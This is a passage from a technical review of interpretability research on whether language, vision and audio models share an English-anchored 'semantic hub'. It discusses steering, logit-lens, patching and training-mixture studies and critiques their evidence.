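The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues compared each sentence with two formulas that had the same structure, so any effect of structure cancelled out. Denning and colleagues tested structure against meaning, and structure had the larger effect. However, they also trained classifiers to find the roles in any subset of the hidden state's dimensions, with little success. That result is harder to reconcile with a hub that represents the meaning of whole sentences. Some attention heads in BERT did capture the roles.

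### Do the English words matter to the computation?

Wu and colleagues used steering to test whether models use the English words that appear during arithmetic and coding. In the arithmetic test, the model would normally complete "4=1+" with "3". The researchers took hidden states from sums written in words, computed the difference between a state that leads to "two" and one that leads to "three", and added it at the plus sign. The model then wrote "4=1+2+1", which is still true, whereas an edit that changed only the next token might have produced the false equation "4=1+2". At the best steering strength, the model made this kind of correction in more than 90% of 846 cases.

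They conclude that the edit affected the model's reasoning as well as its next token. But a language model reads what it has already written, so once it has produced "4=1+2", it might well add "+1" to balance the equation, just as it might if a person had typed the same text. The edit also came late, at layer 25 in Llama-3 and layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2. By then, a state taken from a worded sum may already favour the numeral "2" as well as the word "two". The result shows that states from worded sums can change how the model completes sums in digits, but not that the model normally passes through number words.

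The code test is more informative about English words. Wu and colleagues took 159 calls to "range" with a single argument and tried to make Llama-2 add a starting value of 0. At layer 17, they added the vector for the word "start" minus the vector for "end" at the opening parenthesis. At the best strength, the model wrote the two-argument version in 67% of cases. The difference between "start" and "end" is unlikely to resemble the difference between "0" and the original argument, so the edit probably worked through the argument's role. However, both versions are common in Python, so switching the model from one to the other may not require a very specific edit.

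English words could also appear in the middle layers as a by-product of the training data. Programmers write English comments beside their code, and textbooks contain sums in both digits and words. A model trained on such text might give "three" and "3" similar vectors, or keep "and" as a possible continuation until later layers rule it out.

For arithmetic, this seems more likely than a calculation in English. The number words never clearly lead in Llama-3, and in GPT-J the helix alone has most of the effect of the complete state. Wu and colleagues themselves doubt that number words are a good basis for calculation, because languages build them so differently. The Danish word for 92, "tooghalvfems", encodes 2 + (5 − 0.5) × 20. For code, the "range" result is some evidence that the model uses a representation close to the English word, though that word is also a Python argument name.

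A representation can also arise from patterns in the data and still be useful to the model. Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences that combined three artificial functions with eight artificial languages. Editing the function and language together succeeded 99% of the time in a model that could attend to only the last eight tokens, but only 9% of the time in a model that could attend to the whole sequence, although both predicted the data about equally well. The second model could attend to the earlier tokens again, so it had less need to store the function and language where the researchers made their edits.

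## Images and sound

A language model can process an image once another network has turned the image into vectors of the same length as its token vectors. Usually a vision encoder divides the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A connector, often just two or three layers, then converts these vectors to the right length. If *v*₁ to *vₘ* are the patch vectors and *e*₁ to *eₙ* are the token vectors of the accompanying text, the language model receives the sequence

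proj(*v*₁), …, proj(*vₘ*), *e*₁, …, *eₙ*

where proj is the connector. From then on, each patch has a hidden state at every layer, just as a word does. Models that process sound work in much the same way, with an audio encoder in place of the vision encoder.

Developers train the connector by having the model predict captions, and they can leave the language model unchanged. This complicates the evidence for a semantic hub, because if a text model already has a shared space anchored in English, the connector may only learn to place images in it. The hub would then come from text training, and the finished model's hidden states would be weak evidence of how a model organises several data types when it learns them together.

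LLaVA is a model of this kind, built by adding a connector to the chat model Vicuna. Meta trained Chameleon on text and images together from the beginning, so the model did not start with a representation space already learned from text alone.

### Captions, colours and sounds

Wu and colleagues gave both models 1,000 photographs and their captions. As with translations, they measured how similar the hidden states were for matching pairs and subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs. Matching pairs were more similar in both models, which supports the sharing claim.

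The paper notes that neither LLaVA's nor Chameleon's training explicitly rewards this similarity. But LLaVA's vision encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. LLaVA's patch vectors therefore already reflect a comparison with text before they reach the language model. The Chameleon result doesn't have this problem.

Wu and colleagues then applied the logit lens to LLaVA's patches, using plain red, green, blue and black images (2,304 patches in total). In the middle layers, the share of patches whose top-ranked token was the correct colour word reached just over 20%. The question about colour came before the image in the prompt, which may have made colour words more likely in general, but it couldn't have revealed which colour was correct.

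For photographs, the researchers added up the probabilities of the caption's nouns at each patch. In both LLaVA and Chameleon, these nouns were more probable than nouns from an unrelated caption. A stricter test used labels for the object in each patch. LLaVA's patches matched their own labels much better than random ones, but Chameleon's did so at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. The detailed match between patches and words is much clearer in LLaVA, which could have inherited its text space.

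The audio test used SALMONN, a model that answers questions about sound, and 1,000 ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking" and "playing cello". In the middle layers, the states for a clip and its label were more similar than those for a mismatched pair. The logit lens also gave the words in the correct label a higher probability than those in a random one. SALMONN's input positions don't correspond to identifiable parts of a clip, so there was no audio equivalent of the patch test.

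None of these experiments tests anchoring as the hypothesis defines it, because LLaVA and SALMONN have no token for a patch of red or a quack to compare with the English word. Chameleon converts images into discrete tokens, but these describe a patch's appearance and have no obvious English translations. Wu and colleagues did not report whether red patches lie closer to "red" than to its equivalents in other languages, though this could be tested.

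### Changing a colour or an animal

To test whether Chameleon's image representations causally affect its answers, Wu and colleagues showed it images containing two colours. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the states of one colour's patches with the unembedding row for a new colour minus the row for the old one. They then asked the model which two colours the image contained.

Suppose the image is red and blue, and the edit changes red to green. The edit counts as successful only if the model names green and blue. Blue is a control, because an edit that made the model say "green" whatever it was asked should also affect the answer for blue. At the best layer, the edit succeeded in more than 80% of 48 cases.

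However, the control doesn't rule out every effect on word choice. The edit subtracts "red" and adds "green", but leaves "blue" alone. If it only made "green" more likely and "red" less likely, the model could still answer "green and blue", since it is unlikely to name green twice. Wu and colleagues also tried questions that required more reasoning, such as which country's flag has the two colours, but Chameleon couldn't answer them even without an edit.

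The audio intervention avoids this problem because the inserted word is never the answer. Wu and colleagues played SALMONN 1,000 animal sounds and asked, "Is this animal a mammal?" For a dog's bark, they could add the vector for "duck" minus the vector for "dog" at layer 13. Stronger edits made "yes" less likely for mammals and more likely for other animals. The model apparently used what it had learned about the inserted animal, which is better evidence of a shared representation than repeating a colour.

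Both experiments show that the models can use English word vectors in place of information from an image or a sound, but not that the models normally represent images and sounds this way. The difference is especially clear in Chameleon, where the colour edits usually worked even though the image patches barely matched their labels under the logit lens.

### How readable the patches are

The logit lens may be a poor tool for images because it reads hidden states as predictions of the next token, and a model normally produces no output at image positions. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead compared image patches with words in context. They ran about three million English image captions through each language model and stored the hidden states of the words at eight layers. They then found the five stored states with the highest cosine similarity to each patch.

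GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words fitted the image. A word could count even if it was only conceptually related to the patch or described another part of the image. By this generous standard, 68% of patches were interpretable with the new method and 24% with the logit lens, averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied. Both methods were judged the same way, so the gap suggests that the logit lens misses many interpretable patches. On a patch showing the printed word "couch", the new method returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which are plausible continuations of the word.

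In nine of the models, Krojer and colleagues had trained only the connector, so the language models had never learned from images. Most patches were still readable from the first layer, even with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without any text. These results strongly support the idea that adapter-based models can inherit their shared space, and they show that the shared space doesn't depend on an encoder trained with text, like CLIP.

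Even before the first layer, the patches tended to resemble text states from the middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, more than those from the early layers. In terms of the semantic hub hypothesis, the connector seems to place images almost directly in the hub, whereas words need several layers to get there.

The readings were less consistent in some ready-made models. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the largest drops to a few text states that were the nearest neighbours of most patches, whatever the image showed. After they rescaled each dimension, 50–80% of patches were readable throughout those models. They did not test whether the readings affect the models' answers. Because all the stored captions were in English, the method also can't show whether patches lie closer to English than to other languages.

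Even the logit lens decodes image patches of some objects into readable words in early layers. In examples from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), patches showing a hat or a bowl decoded to the object's name in the earliest layers, while patches showing a plate decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended this kind of reading to the vision encoder. They estimated how small changes to an encoder state affect the language model's last hidden state on average, and used this to translate the encoder state into words. They could read concepts before the model combined the image with any text. But the method goes through the language model, so it produces words however the encoder itself is organised.

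Their interventions are more informative about whether the models use these concepts to produce their answers. Changing the concepts they had read in the models redirected the answers, even to questions that required several steps of reasoning, which goes beyond naming an inserted colour.

### Shared instructions and separate circuits

A model can also share the representation of a task between text and images. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) gave models five text examples of a task, such as "Greece" followed by "Athens". They copied the hidden state just before an answer, which they call a task vector, into a prompt that contained only a picture. In this example, the task of naming a capital came from the text and the country came from the picture.

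These are the average accuracies on six tasks. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%.

| Model | Training | Text examples in the prompt | Task vector from text | Image examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | adapter on a text model | 18% | 32% | – |
| Idefics2 | adapter on a text model | 18% | 51% | 43% |
| Mantis-Fuyu | text and images together | 9% | 31% | 18% |

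Copying one vector into the model worked better than giving it the full text examples, perhaps because the models tended to describe the picture instead of following the examples. Task vectors from the original text models also worked. A vector from Vicuna gave 37% accuracy in LLaVA, and one from Mistral gave 52% in Idefics2. This is direct evidence that adapter-based models keep using representations learned from text. The Mantis-Fuyu result suggests that joint training can also produce shared task vectors.

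In Idefics2, task vectors from text and from images decoded to similar words under the logit lens, such as "headquarters" for the capital-city task. The states of the examples, however, stayed grouped by data type. Text and images therefore shared a representation of the task more clearly than one of the content. Similarly, the multilingual models in Fierro and colleagues' experiments could apply an English instruction to a Spanish subject.

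Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found much less sharing in the components that perform a task. They gave three models five tasks in both image and text form, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. For each version, they looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and neurons that accounts for more than 80% of the model's performance.

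On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero where the models processed the picture or list, 12% where they processed the question, and 38% at the last position, where they produced the answer. Gemma 3, which was trained on images and text together, also had largely separate circuits.

However, different components can do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts of the circuits between the two versions of each task. Swapping the parts that handled the question or produced the answer had little effect, but swapping those that handled the picture or list worked no better than using random components. This fits the hub hypothesis, which predicts separate input routes and a shared later stage. But even the later stage uses many different components for the two data types.

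The models were also less accurate on images than on text, and Nikankin and colleagues suspected that images become similar to text too late in the network. At each layer, they compared a picture's states with those of the equivalent text. Similarity rose slowly and was highest in later layers, after much of the information had moved to the question and answer positions. When they copied image states from later layers into earlier ones, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap to text. The same procedure usually helped text less, so the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

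This seems to conflict with the finding that patches are readable from the first layer, possibly because Nikankin and colleagues compared images and text at the same layer. If early patches resemble text states from the middle layers, a same-layer comparison will show little similarity before the middle layers. The improvement in accuracy still suggests that later image states contain something useful that earlier ones lack.

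### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why simple connectors can fit image vectors into a text model so easily. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, and it compares images and text to different shadows of the same world.

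This differs from the semantic hub hypothesis, which concerns several data types inside one model. In separately trained models, only the arrangement of the vectors can match, as it did in the BERTs that researchers aligned with a rotation. Convergence between models also provides no evidence about causal use, because neither model has access to the other's representations.

Huh and colleagues argue that scale makes representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Larger models can represent more functions, which makes them more likely to find the best representation. But Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different data types contain different information, which may limit how far representations can converge. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

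They tested this with images and captions from Wikipedia. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten other captions closest to its caption in a language model and the ten other images closest to its image in a vision model. The score is the fraction of these neighbours that come from the same pairs, so three matches out of ten give 0.3. Better language models agreed more with vision models.

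The main objection is that larger models can score higher for purely statistical reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity measures rise with the length of the vectors even when the data is unrelated. Studies also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models provide more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the image–caption pairs many times and found the threshold *τ* that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

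max(0, (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*))

where *s* is the original score and 1 is a perfect match. If *s* is 0.40 and *τ* is 0.25, for example, the corrected score is 0.20.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction largely removed the trend for measures that compare the whole arrangement of vectors. The correlation with language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. This preserves Huh and colleagues' main measurement but supports a weaker claim than that the models share a common model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure.

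*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similarity measures cannot settle what a representation is about. A state that occurs for dogs and sometimes for wolves might represent "dog" and occasionally be wrong, or it might represent "dog or wolf". Even an exact match between two models would not show which.

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text and images*, took each item's nearest neighbour in one model and found its rank among the item's neighbours in the other. They averaged and rescaled these ranks to get a score that is close to 0 if the first model predicts the second's neighbours well and about 1 if it does no better than chance. They calculated this score separately in each direction.

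Using captions, the language model DeepSeek-V3 predicted which images were neighbours in the image model DINOv2 with a score of 0.10, where lower is better. CLIP's text and image encoders, which were trained to match each other, scored about 0.25. In the other direction, from DINOv2 to DeepSeek-V3, the score was 0.30, so the separately trained pair did better than CLIP in only one direction. DeepSeek-V3 is also more than a thousand times the size of either CLIP encoder, and each of its inputs combined five captions of the same image.

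Which layers of a vision model best matched text depended on how the model had been trained. The last layers matched best in DINOv2, but the middle layers did in Image GPT, which predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. In DeepSeek-V3, the match with images levelled off about 60% of the way through the network, in the same region where translations predicted each other best.

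## Training models on different language mixtures

Training data could explain why a model's middle-layer representations lie close to English words, why different languages share those representations, or both. If it explains the closeness to English, changing the dominant training language should change which words the logit lens decodes from those layers. Some training mixtures should produce models that represent languages separately if the data explains the sharing.

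### Llama, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM

Wu and colleagues compared models with different dominant languages, using their logit-lens estimate of a hidden state's language. The estimate first assigns each vocabulary token to languages by Bayes' rule:

*p*(language | token) = *p*(token | language) × *p*(language) / Σ *p*(token | *K*) × *p*(*K*)

The sum runs over all languages *K*, and every language has the same *p*(language).

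These equal weights keep the training proportions out of the measure. If *p*(English) were 0.9 and *p*(Chinese) 0.1, to match a model trained mostly on English, a token three times as common in Chinese as in English would still count as 75% English. Any English dominance in the results would then be partly due to the weights.

Even with equal weights, the latent language followed the training data. It was English in the Llama models and Chinese in Baichuan-2. BLOOM had no clear latent language but still aligned translations. The Baichuan-2 result is hard to explain if English leads in other models because of something about the language itself, such as its simple word forms.

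### Models specialised in other languages

*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-2 with eight models, two each specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. In each pair, one was an English-centred model with further training in the language, and the other was trained from scratch on a more balanced mixture. The Japanese pair was Swallow, which is Llama-2 with further training on 90% Japanese and 10% English text, and LLM-jp-3, which was trained on 49% Japanese and 46% English text.

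The models were tested on filling gaps in sentences written in each model's specialised language. Llama-2 relied on English in its middle layers. Most of the models with further training used a mixture of English and their specialised language, with English still more prominent, while those trained from scratch mostly used their specialised language. The exception was the French model Lucie, possibly because some of the English test words are also French words.

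English still leads in most of the models with further training. This is unsurprising for Swallow, whose further training covered only 100 billion tokens, compared with Llama-2's original two trillion, so English still makes up about 86% of its total training text.

Similarity between languages also affects which language the models favour internally. The Japanese models favoured Japanese more when the source or target language was Chinese, and English more when it was French. For example, when LLM-jp-3 translated the French "préparation" into Chinese, the logit lens showed the Japanese word 準備 before the Chinese 准备. However, 準備 is also the Chinese word in traditional characters, so some of the apparently Japanese readings may be Chinese.

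#### Which country is "our country"?

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the latent language affects the content of an answer. They wrote 49 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which mountain is highest. They first named a country, such as the United States or Japan, and recorded each model's answers. They then replaced the name with "our country" and tracked the probability of each country's answer through the layers.

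When the question was in Japanese, Llama-2 favoured the American answer through most of its middle layers and moved towards the Japanese one only near the end. Sometimes it never reached the Japanese answer. For example, when asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", it answered "English". Swallow and LLM-jp-3 favoured the Japanese answers from earlier layers.

"Our country" is ambiguous, so Llama-2 may have interpreted it as the United States. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, an earlier version of the study, avoids this problem in another example, which uses a Japanese prompt about when the school year starts in Japan. Llama-2's middle layers favoured September, when American schools typically start, before the model correctly answered April. The "nine" of September appeared in only one layer of Swallow and not at all in an earlier LLM-jp model. This suggests that anchoring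 can affect facts as well as words, but it is a single example, and the American answer did not determine the output.

#### Why these comparisons are confounded

These models also differ in vocabulary size. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens, Swallow 43,176 and the earlier LLM-jp model 96,867. To score a word made of several tokens, Zhong and colleagues multiply the tokens' probabilities, so a word split into two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each scores 0.25. Part of the increase in Japanese may therefore come from having more Japanese tokens rather than from a change in the hidden states.

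The training mixture is also often unknown. Wu and colleagues treat Baichuan-2 as Chinese-dominant, while Zhong and colleagues class it as balanced and note that its developers have not disclosed the proportions. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) used Qwen2.5 as its Chinese-trained model, yet English was the model's most stable latent language in 33 of 35 conditions, including 8 of the 10 with Chinese questions. This could reflect a large share of English in its training data. It could also be a side effect of the test, which added long passages to the prompts and left the model able to answer almost none of the Chinese questions.

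### From 90% English to none

Harrasse and colleagues avoided most of these problems by training their own models. Four had the same architecture, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and differed only in their mixture of five languages. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training text, and French, German, Arabic and Chinese split the rest equally. A fifth model was trained on equal parts of those four languages and no English. They used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of all five languages so that the vocabulary would not favour English.

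To compare the languages inside each model, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's feed-forward networks with features that are rarely active. At each layer, it computes the features *z* from the hidden state *h*:

*z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The transcoder then reconstructs each feed-forward network's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones.

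For each feature, the researchers counted how many text sequences in each language activated it. From these counts, they calculated the same kind of entropy that Tang and colleagues used for neurons and divided it by its maximum, log 5. A feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, and one active in only one language scores 0. Each layer's score is the average over its features, with more weight given to those that were active more often.

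For all four mixtures with English, the score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model without English had the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. The curves provide little evidence about anchoring, because a feature's entropy doesn't show which language's words a hidden state is closest to.

#### What the entropy curves miss

High entropy also doesn't prove that a feature represents the same meaning in every language, because a feature for numbers or the ends of sentences would score highly too. Harrasse and colleagues therefore traced the features behind individual predictions, such as the word that completes "The opposite of 'men' is".

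In most languages, the correct answer depended on a group of features for men and women. In the 90% English model, this group was missing when the prompt was in Arabic, and the model gave the wrong answer. Artificially activating the group corrected the answer. In the models with 50% English or less, the group also appeared for the Arabic prompt. The training mixture can therefore affect how well a language connects to the shared features, even when the entropy curve keeps its shape. By my calculation from the reported totals, Arabic made up about 89 million of the 90% English model's 3.55 billion training tokens.

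A few features in the late layers helped select the output language, and some were active on more than half of the tokens in their language. Turning off one language's features and adding another's made the answer in the new language rank much higher, although a complete switch usually required further changes. The dominant language had fewer of these features, which fits the idea that it serves as a default.

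Harrasse and colleagues also report that the overlap between features specific to other languages and features specific to English rises from about 77% in the model trained on 20% English to 84% in the model trained on 90% English. These figures don't fit the stated definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. Almost no feature could be specific to two languages under that definition. Without this inconsistency, the figures would be good evidence that the data pulls other languages towards English.

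#### Tokenisation and depth

The tokenizer treated the languages equally, but Arabic was still harder to process than English. Arabic words averaged 1.97 tokens, compared with 1.53 for English, and 89% of the Arabic tokens were fragments with no meaning of their own, compared with 58% in English. The first few layers had to combine these fragments into words before connecting the words to shared features. This may explain why Arabic remained weaker even in the model trained on equal amounts of all five languages.

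The rise and fall in entropy did not appear in a second set of models, which had only four layers. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern requires a minimum model size. But depth may not be the cause, because these models also had fewer parameters and less training data, which consisted of simple children's stories translated into all five languages. Entropy was similar at every layer, so the middle layers were not distinctly more shared across languages than the others, but the languages may still have shared representations.

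Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is a "fundamental architectural property". Their experiment shows that it doesn't depend on English, but not that the architecture alone produces it. The 12-layer models all had the same architecture, and the training data in every mixture had much in common across languages. Text in all five languages describes the same world, and web pages in any of them can contain the same names, numbers and topics.

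### Artificial languages for a board game

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, removed these similarities by inventing several languages that all describe the same board game, Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares. In the simplest kind of language, each move has its own token, and two languages normally share no tokens. The researchers translated each game into one of the languages and trained an eight-layer model to predict the next legal move in that language.

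To test whether the model represents the board the same way in two languages, the researchers trained a probe to identify each square as empty, black or white from the model's hidden states in one language, then tested it in the other. In one bilingual model, probes were about 97% accurate in the language they were trained on but only about 53% accurate in the other. That is about as accurate as a same-language probe on the model's input vectors, before any layer has processed them.

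Hua and colleagues then gave the languages some tokens in common, which they call anchor tokens. They also tested languages that split a move into one to three tokens, and compositional languages that name a square's row and column separately. These are the average accuracies of the probes across languages:

| Language pair | No shared tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both with one token per move | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
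| One token per move and split | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| One token per move and compositional | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Four shared tokens were enough to align every pair of languages. The probe also transferred with 97% accuracy between two languages that had no tokens in common but each shared four with a third language.

The model also used the shared representation. The researchers edited the board state represented in its hidden states and counted errors in the legal moves it then predicted. In an aligned model, edits based on the other language's probe produced an average of 0.20 errors, almost the same as the 0.19 for the language's own probe. In an unaligned model, edits based on the other language's probe produced 2.75 errors, no better than making no edit.

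These results are evidence against a purely architectural explanation, because the same architecture aligned the languages with some training data but not with other data. But the game may make alignment unusually difficult. Othello's starting position looks the same when the board is rotated 180 degrees, so the patterns of play are the same whether a token stands for a square or for the one opposite it. A model could align one language with a rotated version of another, and the probe would score this as a failure. Hua and colleagues did not test this, but it might explain why the languages in models trained on 20 of them formed separate groups, with good alignment only within each group.

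Natural languages have no such symmetry, and word frequencies give further clues to meaning. This may be why the encoders trained on English and Fake-English could align the two languages without shared vocabulary.

However, alignment was not enough for transfer. Hua and colleagues first trained models on a narrow set of games, then on a wider set in only one language. With eight shared tokens, the two languages were well aligned, but the model improved only in the language of the new games and got worse in the other. When the model used the same output tokens for both languages, it improved in both. A model can therefore represent two languages in the same way and still have to learn separately for each how to turn those representations into output.

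### Foreign text in the training data

Real training data contains many possible anchors, including text that mixes languages. Brinton and colleagues argue that models translate through a shared space, but they acknowledge that this space may not develop without translations in the training data.

Even data labeled as English contains text in other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language identifier on six English collections and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. They then checked by hand 200 lines from each collection that the identifier had flagged as non-English. Most were entirely in another language, but some mixed languages or contained translations. Harrasse and colleagues used one of the six collections, OpenWebText,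 in their training data.

The small amount of non-English text in nominally English training data seems to matter. RoBERTa, an encoder trained on such data, was better at part-of-speech tagging in languages that were more common in its data, with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 for its two sizes. Similarity to English was a weaker predictor of tagging performance. Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not retrain the model without the non-English text, so the result doesn't prove that this text caused the difference.

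In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish. They then trained new models without the documents that mixed the two languages, which made up about 2% of the data.

Translation quality fell from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference translations. This was partly because fewer outputs were in the right language. In a sample of translations into German, the share written in German fell from 87% to 44%. The outputs that were in German were also much worse, and often kept the gist but lost details, for example by translating "kids" as "Familie" ("family").

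Restoring only the documents with translations, about 14% of the mixed-language documents, raised the score to 20.2. Restoring those that switched between languages without translating, about 72% of the mixed-language documents, raised it only to 12.4. Scores on most comprehension and reasoning tests barely changed in any version.

To measure sharing directly, Shao and colleagues checked how often the nearest hidden state in the other language belonged to the correct translation. These are the percentages with and without the mixed documents:

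| Layer | Sentences, with | Sentences, without | Words, with | Words, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 60.6 | 55.9 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| 12 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 68.7 | 55.1 |
| 23 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 25.5 | 18.4 |

Sentence alignment in the middle layers hardly depended on the mixed documents, but word alignment suffered much more without them. This supports the view that languages can share representations without translations to connect them. It also shows that a model can align sentences well across languages and still translate badly.

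The filter did not separate the languages completely, though. It applied only to documents whose language entropy was above 0.1, which means roughly 1–2% of the text was in the other language. A German page with a single English phrase could therefore remain. The languages also share an alphabet and many names and related words. If natural languages need as few anchors as those in the Othello experiment, the filtered data still contained plenty of them.

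Removing mixed-language documents had a larger effect in an experiment with Chinese. In *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 60 billion English tokens and only 600 million Chinese ones. When they replaced every document that contained both languages with a monolingual one, the alignment score for parallel sentences fell from 0.66 to 0.43, and perplexity on Chinese Wikipedia rose from 40.5 to 66.0.

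Several factors may explain the difference from Shao and colleagues' results. Chinese had much less data and a different script, so it had fewer other links to English. The filter was also stricter because it counted individual foreign words. However, about half of the original Chinese documents contained some English, often product names or technical terms. Removing these documents probably also changed the subject matter, and the control experiment did not correct for this.

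Wang and colleagues tested each kind of mixed-language text separately. Translated sentences placed beside the originals improved Chinese predictions least, while text that switched language without repeating itself helped more. This contrasts with the translation results of Shao and colleagues, but the tests measure different abilities. A model may learn exact word equivalents from translations and still learn much of what languages have in common from other text.

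The French and German text for Harrasse and colleagues' model without English came from FineWeb2, where Shao and colleagues found pages that mixed those languages with English. Unless Harrasse and colleagues removed such pages, the model probably saw some English, along with names and phrases that connected its four main languages.

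## How the shared space forms during pretraining

Researchers test checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, to find out whether its languages ever had separate representations, because the finished model can't show this. An early checkpoint should be able to use a concept taken from other languages if the shared space forms early, but not if each language starts with its own representations and these merge later.

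### Shared concepts in EuroLLM

In *When Meanings Meet*, Felicia Körner and three co-authors tested 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Like Dumas and colleagues, they used activation patching with states averaged over languages. For example, they inserted the average state for "mill" while the model translated the Estonian "seelik" ("skirt") into French, and checked whether the model wrote "moulin" ("mill").

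The researchers did this for 256 pairs of nouns. When the task was French to English, each average covered 42 translation directions among seven other languages. None of the averages included English. As a control, the researchers took the state from a prompt in which the model only had to copy the English word. English made up half of EuroLLM's data for most of training. If an English concept space had formed first, the copying states should have worked much better than the averages at early checkpoints.

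When the output was in English, the copying states worked best at first, but the averages were close behind. When it was in Chinese or Russian, the averages worked at least as well. For most language pairs, patched translations also matched or beat ordinary ones across the checkpoints. Shared concepts were therefore usable early in training, though not from the start, since many outputs at the first two checkpoints were gibberish.

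Patching helped English output most, Chinese less and Russian least, the same order as their shares of the training data (50%, 3–4% and 2–3%). But three languages are too few to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of script or grammar, and Russian output lost more points than the others for wrong word forms. The input language mattered much less, which is expected because the patch replaces the model's representation of the input word.

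Until the last 10% of training, the translated texts mostly paired another language with English. The developers then added texts aligned across several languages at once. Ordinary translation improved, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian, and the researchers suggest that the new translations were responsible. But the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4% and cut English to 32.5%, and either change could have helped these languages.

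### What the errors show

Native speakers then sorted the patched outputs by type of error. When the model missed the expected word, its answer was more often partly right (such as "drink" for "liquor" or "dress" for "skirt") than completely wrong. It was also more often too general than too specific. This suggests that the averaged states contain roughly the right meaning before the model can turn it into the exact word.

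Some apparent gains from patching reflected little improvement in translation. Changing the translation of "avocat" from "avocado" to "attorney" counted as an improvement because the dataset expected "attorney". Patching also changed the translation of the Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow", although both are correct.

In other cases, patching stopped the model from copying. Given the French "tour", the unpatched model wrote "tour", while the patched model wrote "tower". EuroLLM could copy words consistently by its second checkpoint, and early in training it often copied when it should have translated. Part of patching's early advantage may come from preventing this copying, so the gap between patched and ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of the shared space. The patched answers are still evidence of sharing, since the model had to get "tower" from the states of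 other languages.

### Evidence for gradual merging

Other checkpoint studies describe a slower process. In *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) retrained the encoder XLM-R and saved 39 checkpoints over 1.5 million steps. They trained simple classifiers on its hidden states in one language, then tested them in the same language and in others. By step 20,000, every language had reached at least 98% of its best same-language score at predicting which words depend on each other. Transfer of this skill between languages took 115,000 steps on average to reach that threshold, and transfer on XNLI took 274,000.

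The timing varied greatly between language pairs, and Blevins and colleagues conclude that the encoder learns transfer throughout pretraining. Yet those averages fall only 8% and 18% of the way through training. The 98% threshold is also strict, so transfer could be useful long before a language pair reaches it. The results also depend on the layer, because the last layer got worse at some tasks late in training, while lower layers kept improving and often overtook it.

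Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, studied checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM. They recorded neuron activity for 100 Bible verses in several languages and computed

alignment = average similarity of translations − average similarity of different verses in different languages

This score rose during training, and the number of neurons associated with particular languages fell. However, *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) found that the overlap between languages in BLOOM's grammar-related neurons tended to rise but sometimes dropped severely, especially in smaller models.

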